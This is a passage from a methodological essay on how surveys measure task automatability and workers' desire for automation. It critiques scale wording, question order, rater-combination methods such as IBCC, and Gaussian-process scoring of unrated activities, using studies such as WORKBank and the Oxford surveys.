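| Oxford question | 3 | Technology could do most of this task |
| Job-Futuromat | Not automatable | This task is 0% automatable |
| Machine-learning rubric | 3.83 out of 5 | This task is unusually suitable for machine learning |
| WORKBank, experts | Capability 4 out of 5; H2 or H4 | AI agents need little help, or AI agents cannot manage without people |
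| Time-saving threshold | E2 | This task is exposed to AI |

The rubric score of 88 points assumes that raters give six statements a 5, ten a 4, four a 3 and three a 2. The activity fits two levels on the Human Agency Scale because the scale's definitions mix how much a person contributes with whether the result depends on her. The specialist contributes fairly little, which suggests H2, but the record will not be right without her, which is the definition of H4.

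Now suppose the next version of the program is so accurate that nobody needs to check its work. The Oxford rating rises from 3 to 4, and the Human Agency Scale moves to H1. The Job-Futuromat's score goes from 0% to 100%. The exposure label remains E2, because the program was already saving more than half the time. The rubric score doesn't change either, because the task is just as routine and its stakes are just as high.

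An earlier improvement, from saving 45% of the specialist's time to saving 55%, would have produced the opposite pattern. The exposure label would have changed from E0 to E2, while the Job-Futuromat's score would have stayed at zero. When one of two studies appears to show that automation has "stalled", readers should first check whether its question could have detected the progress.

### Choosing the wording

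Raters don't have to forecast when they are asked how automatable an activity is today. Duckworth and colleagues chose this approach to avoid speculating about future inventions and how quickly people would adopt them. But the ratings become outdated, which matters more when the technology changes within months. A question about a future date stays relevant for longer, but it combines a judgment about the task with a forecast of AI progress. Two raters who agree about the task may give different answers because one expects faster progress.

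Whichever date researchers choose, they need to use it consistently. Brüll and colleagues describe the employers' estimates as beliefs about the next decade in their introduction, but as beliefs about 2024 in their account of the survey. Only estimates for 2024 are comparable with the Job-Futuromat, which is based on current technology. If some employers had the coming decade in mind, their low estimates would be even further from the experts'.

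A question about what can be automated "today" also needs a rule on whether to count products that nobody has built yet. The journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that about 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by the language model alone, but just over 46% could when current and likely future software built on the model is included. The Oxford question has no such distinction, so each expert had to decide how much engineering "exists today" could include. A survey could ask separately about products on the market and products that a competent team could build from existing parts.

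Whether a survey should ask about full or partial automation depends on what the results are for. A yes-or-no question about full automation suits someone who wants to know which tasks could run without staff, but it discards most of the information about tasks like the record-keeping above, where a person's work shrinks but does not disappear. A scale with several levels keeps that information, and researchers who want a strict measure can still count only the 4s on the Oxford scale.

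If a scale has an odd number of answers, the middle one needs a specific meaning. In the machine-learning rubric, a 3 is "neither agree nor disagree", which might mean that a statement is half true, that it doesn't apply, or that the rater doesn't know. All three count as neutral suitability and pull the average toward the middle. H3, the midpoint of the Human Agency Scale, describes a definite situation, so raters have less reason to choose it when they don't know the answer. A scale with an even number of answers, such as the Oxford scale, has no midpoint for unsure raters to choose.

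Surveys should never code "unsure" as a number between the other answers, because that would record an expert who doesn't know whether a machine could calibrate a scanner as saying it could do half the work. It would help to offer separate answers for not knowing the task, which calls for a better description, and not knowing the technology, which calls for a different expert. Duckworth and colleagues also asked experts how confident they were overall. The average was 67.9, presumably out of 100, but one rating for all of an expert's answers doesn't show which tasks she was guessing about.

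Examples of current systems help raters picture the same technology. Eloundou and colleagues described several, including software that suggests live replies to customer service agents, and added five example tasks with labels and explanations. But raters may copy the examples. One of the five is prescribing medication for allergies, labeled E2 even though a person must still make the final decision. Someone who has just read it will probably rate other medical tasks higher. Examples also go out of date quickly, and a list from 2023 would make today's raters underestimate AI.

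Small changes in wording can also matter. When GPT-4 labeled tasks using two slightly different versions of the rubric, its choices among no exposure, direct exposure and exposure through added software matched only 76% of the time. Some mismatches may be random variation in the model's answers, and people may respond to wording changes differently than GPT-4 does. Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4's labels were sensitive to the rubric's wording, its level of detail and whether it included examples. They gave people a slightly different version to avoid influencing them too much. A research team can run a similar check on people by giving each of two wordings to a random half of its panel before the main survey.

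A question that settles most of these points might be: "Using products that a hospital could buy today, and ignoring their cost, how much of this activity could a machine do as well as a competent worker?" The answers could be "none of it", "less than half", "more than half, but a person is still needed" and "all of it, with nobody checking", followed by the two kinds of "Unsure". This question is longer than the Oxford one, but raters need to read the assumptions only once, before the first activity.

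## Asking whether people want an activity automated

The main evidence of what people want automated is what they say when asked. A desirability rating therefore cannot be refuted the way an engineer could refute a panel's claim that no machine can do an activity, by building one that does. This makes the wording of the question matter at least as much as it does for automatability, and the two main surveys worded it quite differently.

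### Two scales

Frühwirt and Duckworth asked healthcare workers how desirable it would be for them if their activities "could be completely automated". Shao and colleagues asked WORKBank's participants to suppose that an AI system could do a task completely, and then asked: "how much do you want it to do it for you?"

| Score | Oxford healthcare survey | WORKBank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very undesirable | Not at all |
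| 2 | Undesirable | Slightly |
| 3 | Desirable | Moderately |
| 4 | Very desirable | A lot |
| 5 | (no such answer) | Entirely |

The Oxford scale, which also allowed "Unsure", has a negative and a positive side, divided at 2.5. WORKBank's scale starts at no desire for automation, so a 2 already expresses a weak desire. People who strongly oppose automating a task therefore have to give the same answer as people who merely see no need to automate it.

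This affects any count of "positive" answers. Shao and colleagues call workers' attitude to a task positive if the average rating is above 3, which is true of 46.1% of the 844 tasks. This cutoff wrongly treats "moderately" as neutral. If everyone on a panel would mildly welcome the automation of a task, they would answer "desirable" on the Oxford scale, and the task would count as positive. In WORKBank they would answer "slightly", and the same task would be among the 53.9% that are not positive.

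Other cutoffs give very different results. Only 6.16% of WORKBank's tasks average 2 or less, so about 94% average above "slightly". At the other end, 7.11% average 4 or more. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which reuses the ratings to decide how much weight AI test questions should get, sets the cutoff for strong desire at 3.5. All of these cutoffs are defensible if the reader knows which answer they correspond to. But the 46.1% figure doesn't mean that workers oppose automating the other tasks.

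The lack of a neutral point matters less for ranking tasks. *JobBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, used WORKBank to find the duties that people in each occupation want to delegate. Finding them only requires knowing which duties score reliably higher than others.

WORKBank's answers are also ambiguous because "entirely" fits a question about how much of a task someone wants to hand over better than one about how much they want it automated. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the question to a language model playing a worker, and in their prompt they defined the answers as shares of the task. "Slightly" meant small parts of it, "moderately" about half and "a lot" most. Under this reading, a 3 is the midpoint between keeping the whole task and giving it all away, and Shao and colleagues' cutoff makes more sense. But the question Shao and colleagues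 published has only the bare labels, so some participants probably rated how strongly they felt and others how much they would hand over.

The Oxford scale has the opposite problem, because it forces people to take sides. Survey designers sometimes do this deliberately. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, left the neutral option out of a question about remote work, citing research that people choose it to avoid thinking. But a surgeon may have thought about whether to automate ordering supplies and not care either way. If she answers "Unsure", researchers can't tell whether she is indifferent or undecided.

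If people who are indifferent to automating an activity tend to pick the more agreeable answer, desirability scores rise. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, lists this tendency to agree among the well-known biases of surveys. The bias may have raised the average predicted desirability of 2.83, from which Frühwirt and Duckworth conclude that healthcare workers are open to automating many of their activities.

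A scale could avoid both problems by running from "I would strongly prefer to keep doing this" to "I would strongly prefer a machine to do it", with "I don't mind either way" in the middle. A separate question could measure how much of the task people would hand over.

### What participants answered first

WORKBank's participants answered many other questions before they came to desire. In the opening interview they described their job, listed their tasks and tools, and explained how they carried out the three tasks that took the most time. The last interview question was "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?" They then went through each task in this order:

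1. Whether they had done the task before
2. How well they knew it, and how closely it related to their core skills or unique strengths
3. How worried they would be about being replaced if an AI could do it completely
4. How much they enjoyed it, leaving salary aside
5. How much they wanted an AI to do it

Shao and colleagues asked about worry over job loss and enjoyment of the task before asking about desire for automation, so that workers would consider both. They stress that workers were positive about automating 46.1% of tasks even after doing so, which implies that the reminders lower desire. This is plausible for worry, since people who have just imagined losing their jobs may be less willing to have their work automated. But asking about enjoyment may lower desire to automate tasks people love and raise it for tasks they hate. The last interview question is worded as if the participant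 will use AI, which may raise desire for every task.

The order of the questions can also affect correlations. People like to appear consistent, so someone who has just said she loves a task might feel silly saying she wants it automated. The correlation between enjoying a task and wanting it automated may therefore be stronger than it would be if the two questions were far apart.

A split-sample test would measure these effects. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would rate desire before worry and enjoyment, and the other half would follow WORKBank's order. The researchers would compare the average desire ratings, the share of tasks scoring above 3 and the correlations. They would have to randomize people rather than tasks, because anyone who has rated one task will expect the same questions about the next. A third group could skip the worry and enjoyment questions.

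With 750 workers in each half, chance would be unlikely to produce a difference in average desire of more than about an eighth of a step. Most of WORKBank's averages lie fairly close to 3, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, moving all of them by even an eighth of a step would change the 46.1% by seven or eight percentage points.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on how to regulate AI, presented blocks of questions about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare in random order to test whether a block's position affected the results. Position barely changed the effect of safety as a policy's objective. But the effect of government regulation was 0.040 larger when a block came second, and 0.029 larger when it came third, than when it came first. Researchers can't easily guess in advance which results order will affect.

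Such a test would not show which order is better. A first reaction may predict how people respond when their employer announces new software, but a considered answer is a better guide to what they would choose if someone consulted them properly.

The Oxford healthcare survey could use a similar test, because the same workers rated both automatability and desirability. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.29. Frühwirt and Duckworth suggest that personal preferences may have influenced the automatability ratings. Changing the order of the questions might show whether this happened.

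### Enjoyment, worry and the reasons people give

Across WORKBank's tasks, desire for automation has a rank correlation of -0.28 with enjoyment and -0.22 with worry about job loss. A correlation of -1 with enjoyment would mean that ranking tasks by enjoyment gave the exact reverse of ranking them by desire for automation. Workers tend to want automation less for tasks they enjoy, but enjoyment accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how tasks rank on desire, and worry for about 5%. There must be many enjoyable tasks that workers would still want automated, perhaps because they take too long.

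The correlation with worry is harder to interpret. A bookkeeper may be sick of reconciling accounts and still answer "not at all" when asked whether she wants the task automated, because she expects to lose her job once software can do it. Her answer reflects the consequences she expects more than her feelings about the task. A survey could separate the two by asking a random half of the panel to suppose that their job and pay are safe.

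How much people want a task automated also depends on who is answering. In Shao and colleagues' statistical model, workers with more than ten years of experience rated their desire for automation about 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years. The researchers describe the relationship with income as positive, but people earning $30,000 to $60,000 wanted automation more than those earning $86,000 to $165,000. After the model accounted for such characteristics, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings.

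Surveys of software developers suggest that professional identity also influences how much automation people accept. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), 448 developers gave 1,476 ratings of how much autonomy they would accept from AI in particular tasks. The study tested whether these ratings depended on how valuable the task was, how demanding it was, how accountable the developer was for it, and how much the developer identified with it. Only identity had a statistically significant effect, and it was modest. Developers who identified more with a task accepted less autonomy (standardized coefficient of -0.13).

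An earlier study, *AI Where It Matters* (2025), hypothesized that value, accountability and demands would each make developers more open to AI support. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that they did, and that identity again made developers less open. The two studies differ on three of the four influences, probably because developers can accept AI support without accepting AI autonomy. One developer in *You Shall Not Pass!* wrote that "AI can support but shouldn't lead". WORKBank's question supposes that the AI does the whole task, so it is closer to the question about autonomy. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that people don't want any help.

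WORKBank's participants could also tick reasons for wanting a task automated. In 69.4% of cases, they said automation would free up time for higher-value work. They called the task repetitive or tedious in 46.6% of cases, expected better quality in the same share, and found the task stressful or draining in 25.5%. The two remaining options were that the task was difficult and that automation would help them handle more output.

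All six options favor automation, and only people who had rated their desire at 3 or more saw them. Those who answered "not at all" or "slightly" were not asked why. Shao and colleagues therefore count an individual rating of 3 as "pro-automation" here, although they do not count a task with an average of exactly 3 as "positive". The most popular reason is also flattering, since it implies that the worker has more important things to do and that her employer will let her spend the saved time on them.

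The best evidence on objections comes from the interviews. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28.0% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% distrusted the technology's accuracy or reliability, 23.0% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% said it lacked human qualities. This means that about 13% of all participants brought up distrust and about 6% brought up job loss. These are objections to AI at work in general, so they don't show why a worker wanted to keep a particular task.

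### Pointless tasks and meaningful tasks

Two papers from 2026 use the same sample of 202 American workers, recruited through Prolific, who rated 171 tasks in 22 occupations. The researchers included a task only if at least three participants knew it very well.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, examined whether people want to hand over work that seems pointless to them. They based their scale on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider worthless. Participants rated their agreement with five statements on a five-point scale:

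- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to the organization's goals.
- They do it only for bureaucracy or appearances.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.

The five items seem to measure much the same thing. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how closely the answers move together, was 0.877 out of 1, and a single factor explained 59.7% of the variation. But all five items are worded so that agreeing means the task is pointless, so a habit of agreeing with statements would also push the answers in the same direction. Reversing the wording of two items would be an easy way to check for this.

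The researchers took their question about desire for automation from WORKBank. In 620 ratings, a one standard deviation increase in pointlessness went with a 0.39-step increase in desire for automation (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48) and a 0.22-step decrease in how much human involvement people thought the task would need (0.13 to 0.30). For example, processing loan applications scored high on pointlessness, and planning fundraising events scored low.

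Ghia and colleagues conclude that tasks that seem pointless are natural candidates for automation. Their analysis may not quite show this, because they say that their model included each task as a fixed effect. Taken literally, this means that they compared workers who rated the same task, and found that those who considered it more pointless were keener to have it automated. This result describes differences between workers rather than between tasks. For example, someone who is fed up with her job may rate all her tasks as pointless and want them all automated, even if her colleagues find the same tasks worthwhile. Comparing tasks would require a reliable average for each one, and the study has fewer than four ratings per task.

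People may also find a task pointless even though it serves compliance or accountability, as Ghia and colleagues point out. When a task really is useless, the obvious solution is to stop doing it, but participants could only say how much they wanted an AI to do it. A survey could offer the answer "nobody should have to do this".

Ranjit and colleagues used a much longer questionnaire about meaning at work. Its 33 items consist of the five on pointlessness, five on the task's value, six on status, five on human abilities such as empathy and judgment, and 12 on well-being. The status items cover a motive that WORKBank's questions leave out. For example, a manager may want to keep writing a dull weekly report because she worries she would be less visible without it.

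The paper's main results are about exposure to AI, not desire for automation. Ranjit and colleagues used a patent-based index to identify the computer tasks AI was most likely to affect, then compared them with less exposed tasks. On a five-point scale, the exposed tasks scored higher for requiring novel ideas or creativity (by 0.29), making people happy (0.13) and giving them freedom in how to do the work (0.11). They scored lower for in-person interaction (by 0.23), emotional awareness (0.21), building relationships (0.15) and social support (0.11).

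These effect sizes come from ratings by GPT-4o, not from the 202 workers. Ranjit and colleagues had the model imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks, and the comparison used 5,528 of them. The model's ratings differed from those of real workers by 1.10 steps on average, only slightly more than workers differed from each other. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes random errors, but it would not remove a consistent tendency by the model to describe certain tasks as creative.

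The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the human ratings alone, and six of the seven differences were in the same direction as before. The exception was creativity, which had shown the largest difference. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that people underestimated how novel their tasks were. However, workers are better judges than a language model of how their tasks feel to do.

These results, together with WORKBank's correlation between enjoying a task and wanting it automated, suggest that AI may be extending to some tasks that workers would rather keep. The evidence is indirect and the differences are small.

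### Supposing that the machine works

Both surveys asked people to suppose complete automation, to keep their doubts about the technology separate from their wishes. But neither question specifies how well the task would be done, whether there would be errors, who would have to check for them, or who would take the blame. Two doctors who want the same thing may therefore answer the Oxford question differently if one imagines flawless notes and the other imagines her hospital's current software.

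If participants assume that the machine is reliable, their answers leave out distrust, the objection that WORKBank's workers raised most often in their interviews. A worker could then give a high score and still refuse every product on the market. This is fine for finding out what engineers should build, but not for a hospital that wants to know which software its staff would use next month. Asking about both a perfect machine and today's products would show how much of the resistance comes from distrust.

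People's answers about an imaginary machine may also differ from how they would use a real one. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which surveyed attitudes to AI in two waves, acknowledges this limitation of hypothetical scenarios. It also acknowledges that participants may have understood AI differently despite being given a definition. A trial in which workers hand over a task for a month and then say whether they want it back would provide much stronger evidence, but few researchers could run one for hundreds of tasks.

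The questions also don't specify how the time saved would be used. A therapist who no longer has to write reports might spend more time with each patient, which she may welcome, or her clinic might book more patients, which she may dread.

### Whose wishes count

Frühwirt and Duckworth put healthcare workers' wishes first partly because these workers are central to the healthcare system. The researchers also cite work suggesting that automation in primary care will help staff cope with growing demand and is not expected to lead to job losses. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, had participants think about losing their jobs before answering. Desirability scores from the two surveys may differ for this reason alone.

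Customers' and patients' views matter most when automating a task the worker wants to hand over would affect the quality of what they receive. According to *JobBench*, reporters most want to hand over checking facts across several sources. Their readers might want a person to keep doing it, or might prefer a machine if it caught more mistakes. Researchers could ask readers too, but would have to reword the question, because a reporter would take "for you" to mean less work, while a reader would think of how trustworthy the article is. They should report the two groups' answers separately, since an average would hide any conflict between them.

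Ranjit and colleagues note that managers, vendors and technical teams, often under pressure to improve efficiency, tend to decide which tasks to automate before workers can agree or take part. They recommend formal consultation and collective bargaining over AI. Without such measures, a high desirability score does little to predict whether a task will be automated, because a firm may automate the tasks its staff enjoy and leave them the tedious ones if that saves more money.

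Surveying employers as well would show where their plans conflict with workers' wishes. Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax firms and told a random group of employers how automatable their staff's work was, to see how they would respond. Researchers could use the same design to test whether managers change their plans when they learn which tasks their staff want to give up.

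## Turning many ratings into one score, and scoring activities nobody rated

Researchers have to combine a dozen or so answers per task into one score before they can tell a manager which tasks the staff want to give up, or which ones a machine could do. They also need scores for the activities that nobody rated, which are usually the large majority. Both steps can change the results substantially.

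### Three simple rules

Suppose five experts rate a task on the Oxford scale and answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.

| Rule | Score | Score if one expert moves from 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Median (middle answer) | 3 | 3 |
| Most common answer | 4 | 3 |

A study that used the most common answer would call this task completely automatable, while one that used the median would report that it still needs a person. The mean responds to every answer, which helps when ranking hundreds of tasks, but it treats the steps of the scale as equally large. The median relies only on the order of the answers, but it takes very few values, so many tasks tie. The most common answer ignores the order and can change sharply when one person changes their answer.

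A majority vote is stricter still, because an answer needs more than half of the votes, and no answer in this example has that many. In *From Occupations to Tasks*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had five experts sort tasks into three classes: fully automatable, partly automatable with a person involved, and unlikely to be automated. A class needed "more than three votes" to become a task's label. Five votes can split 3–2 or 2–2–1, so this rule should have left some tasks without a label. Yet the paper reports labels for all 13,199 tasks in the sample. Either at least four experts agreed on every task, or the team settled split votes in some other way.

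All of these rules give a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. They also don't adjust for differences in how people use the scale, even when someone never gives a 4.

### Learning each rater's habits

Duckworth and colleagues combined their experts' answers with Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination (IBCC), which jointly estimates how each rater tends to answer and what label each task should have. The idea goes back to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a method for estimating observers' error rates. Ghahramani and Kim developed a version for machine learning in *Bayesian Classifier Combination* (2003), in which the raters can be people or programs.

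The method assumes that each task has one true label, which nobody observes. It also assumes that each rater has a table of error tendencies, known as a confusion matrix. On the Oxford scale, the table has a row for each possible true label and a column for each possible answer. One cell might contain the probability that a certain expert answers 3 when the true label is 4. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012), which the Oxford team also cites, fills in the tables by alternating between two calculations. In outline, the procedure is:

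1. Give every rater a starting table that assumes she is better than chance, by adding a few imaginary ratings in which the correct answer is the most common one.
2. Use the tables to calculate how probable each label is for each task.
3. Treat those probabilities as the provisional truth, count how each rater answered when the label was 1, 2, 3 or 4, and update her table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

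In step 2, the probability of a label is proportional to the label's overall frequency multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the answer she gave if that label were true.

For example, suppose that Ana rates a task 4, Ben rates it 3 and Cara rates it 1, and that all four labels are equally common. The middle columns show how likely each rater would be to give their rating under each true label. The figures are invented, but the method uses the same arithmetic.

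| True label | Ana answers 4 | Ben answers 3 | Cara answers 1 | Product | Probability of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0008 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0019 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0840 | 75% |

By this method, the task is probably a 4, although only Ana rated it 4 and the mean rating is 2.67. Cara's column is nearly flat because she agreed with her colleagues on other tasks only slightly more often than chance, so her answer has little effect on the result. Ben is cautious and often answers 3 when the label turns out to be 4, so his 3 is evidence for a 4.

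Ben's 0.60 comes from step 3. Suppose the starting table contains five imaginary ratings for tasks whose true label is 4: two 4s and one each of 1, 2 and 3. Ben actually rated five such tasks, each as a 3. His probability of answering 3 is (1 + 5) ÷ (5 + 5), or 0.60.

### Why the scores move toward 1 and 4

When a task's true label is 4, the top of the scale, raters can only err by answering too low, so any error pulls the mean below 4. If nine experts answer 4 and four answer 3, the mean is 3.69. IBCC will usually treat the four 3s as mistakes and return a 4 with near certainty, because it multiplies the evidence from all 13 people. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, where errors can only raise the mean.

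Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that their combined labels are more polarized than plain averages, and that a model trained on averages makes smaller errors because averages cluster in the middle and are easier to predict. They still prefer the combined labels as a better guide to the truth when raters are only partly reliable.

Whether it is right to discount the four experts who answered 3 depends on why they disagreed with the others. If they overlooked an existing product, discounting their answers makes sense. But they may have noticed that the task description covers some cases machines can handle and some they can't. In that case, 3 is the better answer, and the method has discarded it as noise.

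The method suits desirability even less. Frühwirt and Duckworth appear to have combined healthcare workers' desirability ratings in the same way, although the question began with "For you". If nine therapists want report writing automated and three would hate it, the three have a different preference, not a mistaken view of some true level of desirability. For preferences, a count of the answers is more informative than a label that treats the minority as unreliable.

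### How much the weighting helps

*Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* tested IBCC on ratings from volunteers who searched telescope images for supernovae (exploding stars), and IBCC beat both the mean and majority voting. Results were more mixed in Ghahramani and Kim's tests, where the raters were computer programs. On satellite images, with programs of different types, IBCC had an error rate of 12.4% and majority voting 14.6%. Weighting can't achieve much if the raters are all about equally good, and both methods had error rates of about 15% when the programs were of the same type, trained on separate data.

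We should expect less from it in automation surveys for three reasons. First, Ghahramani and Kim used items with known true labels to anchor the error tables, and found in early experiments that the method seemed to work less well without them. Automation surveys normally have no known labels, so the only measure of a rater's reliability is how often she agrees with the other raters.

The method is called "independent" because it assumes that raters don't share blind spots. When they do, their agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Ghahramani and Kim warn that several poor raters who make the same mistakes can outweigh one good rater, which pushes the result back toward a majority vote. For example, if most of a panel has never heard of a new warehouse robot, the one robotics specialist who has will look unreliable. Later models, such as Trick and Rothkopf's in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion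 with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, also estimate the correlation between raters, which takes more data.

The third problem is that each person rates few tasks. An error table for a four-step scale has 12 independent numbers, since each row must add up to 1. The Oxford technical experts gave about 29 ratings each, and the healthcare workers about 17. The supernova test kept only volunteers who had classified at least 50 examples of each class. With 17 ratings, the imaginary ratings from step 1 probably strongly influence the table.

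A survey could reduce the first problem by including a few tasks with known answers, such as sorting mail by postcode, which machines have done for decades. Publishing the mean next to the combined score would also help, because readers could see where the weighting changed the result.

### From 314 activities to 2,067

Once they had a label for each task, Duckworth and colleagues averaged the labels of tasks that belong to the same work activity and rounded the result to the nearest half point. Averaging assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, an assumption they had wanted to avoid. The experts rated 350 tasks, which yielded labels for 314 activities, so a typical activity's label must come from only one or two of its roughly ten tasks.

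To score the other 1,753 activities, Duckworth and colleagues needed to know how those activities resembled the labeled ones. O*NET rates the importance of many characteristics for each occupation on a scale of 1 to 5. The team used the ratings for 35 skills, 33 areas of knowledge and 52 abilities, or 120 numbers per occupation. They gave each task the 120 numbers of its occupation, then calculated each activity's numbers as a weighted average over its tasks.

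A task's weight is the product of two shares, divided by the total of these products so that the weights add up to 1:

weight of a task ∝ (its importance ÷ total importance of its occupation's tasks) × (its importance ÷ total importance of the activity's tasks)

Suppose an activity consists of one task from a clerk's job and one from a counselor's, both with an importance of 4. The clerk has ten tasks with a total importance of 40, and the counselor has 20 with a total of 80. The first share is then 0.10 for the clerk's task and 0.05 for the counselor's. The second share is 0.5 for both, so the clerk's task gets two-thirds of the weight. If clerical knowledge scores 4.5 for clerks and 3.0 for counselors, it scores 4.0 for the activity. The number of people in each occupation doesn't affect this score.

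The team then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new case mainly from the known cases that most resemble it. Apart from a scaling factor, the version they chose measures the similarity of two activities as

similarity = exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their lists of 120 numbers and ℓ is a length that the model learns from the data. Two activities with identical lists have a similarity of 1. At a distance of ℓ it falls to 0.61, and at three times that distance to 0.01. If nothing similar has a label, the prediction drifts toward a default value.

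### Turning a hidden value into a rating

The Gaussian process predicts a hidden value, f, which can be any number. To connect it with answers on an ordered scale, the team used a method by Chu and Ghahramani (2005), which places thresholds along the line of possible values. An activity whose hidden value lies below the first threshold most likely gets the lowest label, one between the first and second thresholds most likely gets the next label, and so on. The boundaries are blurred to allow for noise in the ratings. The probability of label k is

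P(label k) = Φ((aₖ − f) ÷ σ) − Φ((aₖ₋₁ − f) ÷ σ)

Here aₖ and aₖ₋₁ are the thresholds above and below label k, and σ is the amount of noise. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The second term is 0 for the lowest label, and the first term is 1 for the highest label. This part of the model is called the ordinal likelihood.

A simplified example uses only the four whole labels, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, a hidden value of 2.8 and noise of 0.5. The probability of a 3 is Φ(1.4) − Φ(−0.6), which is 0.919 − 0.274, or about 64%. The probability is 27% for a 2, 8% for a 4 and less than 1% for a 1. The average of the four labels, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.80. This averaging can produce a score such as 3.21, which no expert could have given as an answer. With half points, there are seven labels and six thresholds.

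This model doesn't require equal steps, because the thresholds can be any distance apart, but someone has to set or estimate them. In a later version of GPflow, the software that the Oxford team used, the user sets the thresholds and the software estimates the noise. A user who spaces the thresholds evenly is still assuming equal steps.

The model also replaced the scores of the 314 activities that already had labels. Frühwirt and Duckworth, who used the same kind of model for healthcare, say this allows the model to "correct/update" the experts' opinions. A published score can therefore differ a lot from the ratings people gave the activity.

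### How accurate the predictions are

Duckworth and colleagues tested the model with ten-fold cross-validation, hiding each tenth of the labels in turn and predicting it from the rest. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within half a point of the hidden label.

| Method | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process with ordinal likelihood | 64.5% |
| Gaussian process without it | 64.3% |
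| Neural network | 60.4% |
| Always guessing the mean | 57.5% |
| Random forest | 51.7% |
| Ordinal regression | 45.1% |
| Random guesses in proportion to the labels | 37.4% |

The best model beat always guessing the mean by seven percentage points, or about 22 of the 314 activities, but it still missed by more than half a point for about 111 of them. Half a point either way is a generous margin because it covers a third of the scale. Guessing the mean does well because more than half of the labels lie within half a point of it. The ordinal likelihood barely improved the accuracy, but its results varied much less from one round of the test to the next.

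The 120 characteristics contain only a little information about how experts rate an activity, so the score for a single unrated activity is a weak prediction of what the panel would have said. Averages over large groups of activities are more reliable, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction. Frühwirt and Duckworth report no comparable test for their healthcare models, which were trained on fewer ratings.

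### Activities inherit their occupations' features

Some of the errors go in the same direction. O*NET's 120 numbers describe occupations, and each task inherits its occupation's numbers. A therapist's paperwork therefore gets the same high number for psychology as her therapy sessions. If only one occupation performs an activity, the activity has that occupation's numbers, so the model has to give the same score to every activity that only that occupation performs.

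This may explain the odd results for record-keeping. The technical model gives "Store records or related materials" 3.92 and "Enter patient or treatment data into computers" 3.21, but "Maintain client records" only 1.82. Entering patient data and maintaining client records have a lot in common, and the experts' combined label for client records was 3.0. But counselors and social workers probably do much of the client record-keeping, and their other activities scored low. In the model, an extra point of psychology knowledge lowers an activity's score by 0.10 on average, while an extra point of clerical knowledge raises it by 0.14. Similarly, "Maintain student records", which presumably falls to teachers, has a label of 3.5 but a model score of 1.55.

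The effect also works in the other direction. "Confer with customers or designers to determine order specifications" scores 3.80, and "Confer with clients to exchange information" scores 2.24. Both involve talking to customers, but the first probably scores higher because it is done by people who make garments and jewelry, work that the model rates as highly automatable.

Healthcare workers' desirability scores show the same pattern. Three very different activities all score 3.54: maintaining client records, counseling people with substance abuse issues, and collaborating with other professionals to assess clients' needs. Therapists may be happy to hand over the records, but they are much less likely to be equally happy to hand over the counseling, since "Counsel clients on mental health or personal achievement" scores only 1.65. The most likely explanation is that the same few occupations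 perform all three activities, so the model has little data to separate their scores.

One solution is to predict ratings from the wording of the task. Xu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on their experts' labels to classify tasks by their wording. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of tasks in each class that it finds, was 0.79 out of 1. This isn't comparable with the Oxford team's 64.5%, since the labels and the measure are different. The team also used GPT-4 to create more training examples by paraphrasing tasks, so the score may be too high if paraphrases of the same task appeared in both the training and the test data. Still, a model that uses wording might classify "maintain records" as clerical work, whoever does it.

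Newer studies give a language model both kinds of information. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) has models score each task from its text and from O*NET survey answers about the occupation, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussions. The prompt includes a warning that these answers are averages for the whole occupation, "not task-level measurements", a distinction the Oxford model could not make.

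### Language models as raters

*Generative AI and jobs: a refined global index of occupational exposure* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to combine human ratings with a language model. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and NASK, a Polish state research institute, conducted it to score the tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, for exposure to generative AI. According to a summary by Aix-Marseille University, 1,640 workers in Poland gave 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, out of 29,753 in the Polish classification. This is about 32 ratings per worker and 18 per task, more than in any of the three main surveys.

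In NASK's *How will generative AI affect the labour market?*, the researchers compared the workers' ratings with a survey of international experts, then held several rounds of discussion modeled on the Delphi method. In a typical Delphi study, experts give their ratings separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and rate again. The results formed a knowledge base that an AI system used to score the tasks in the international classification.

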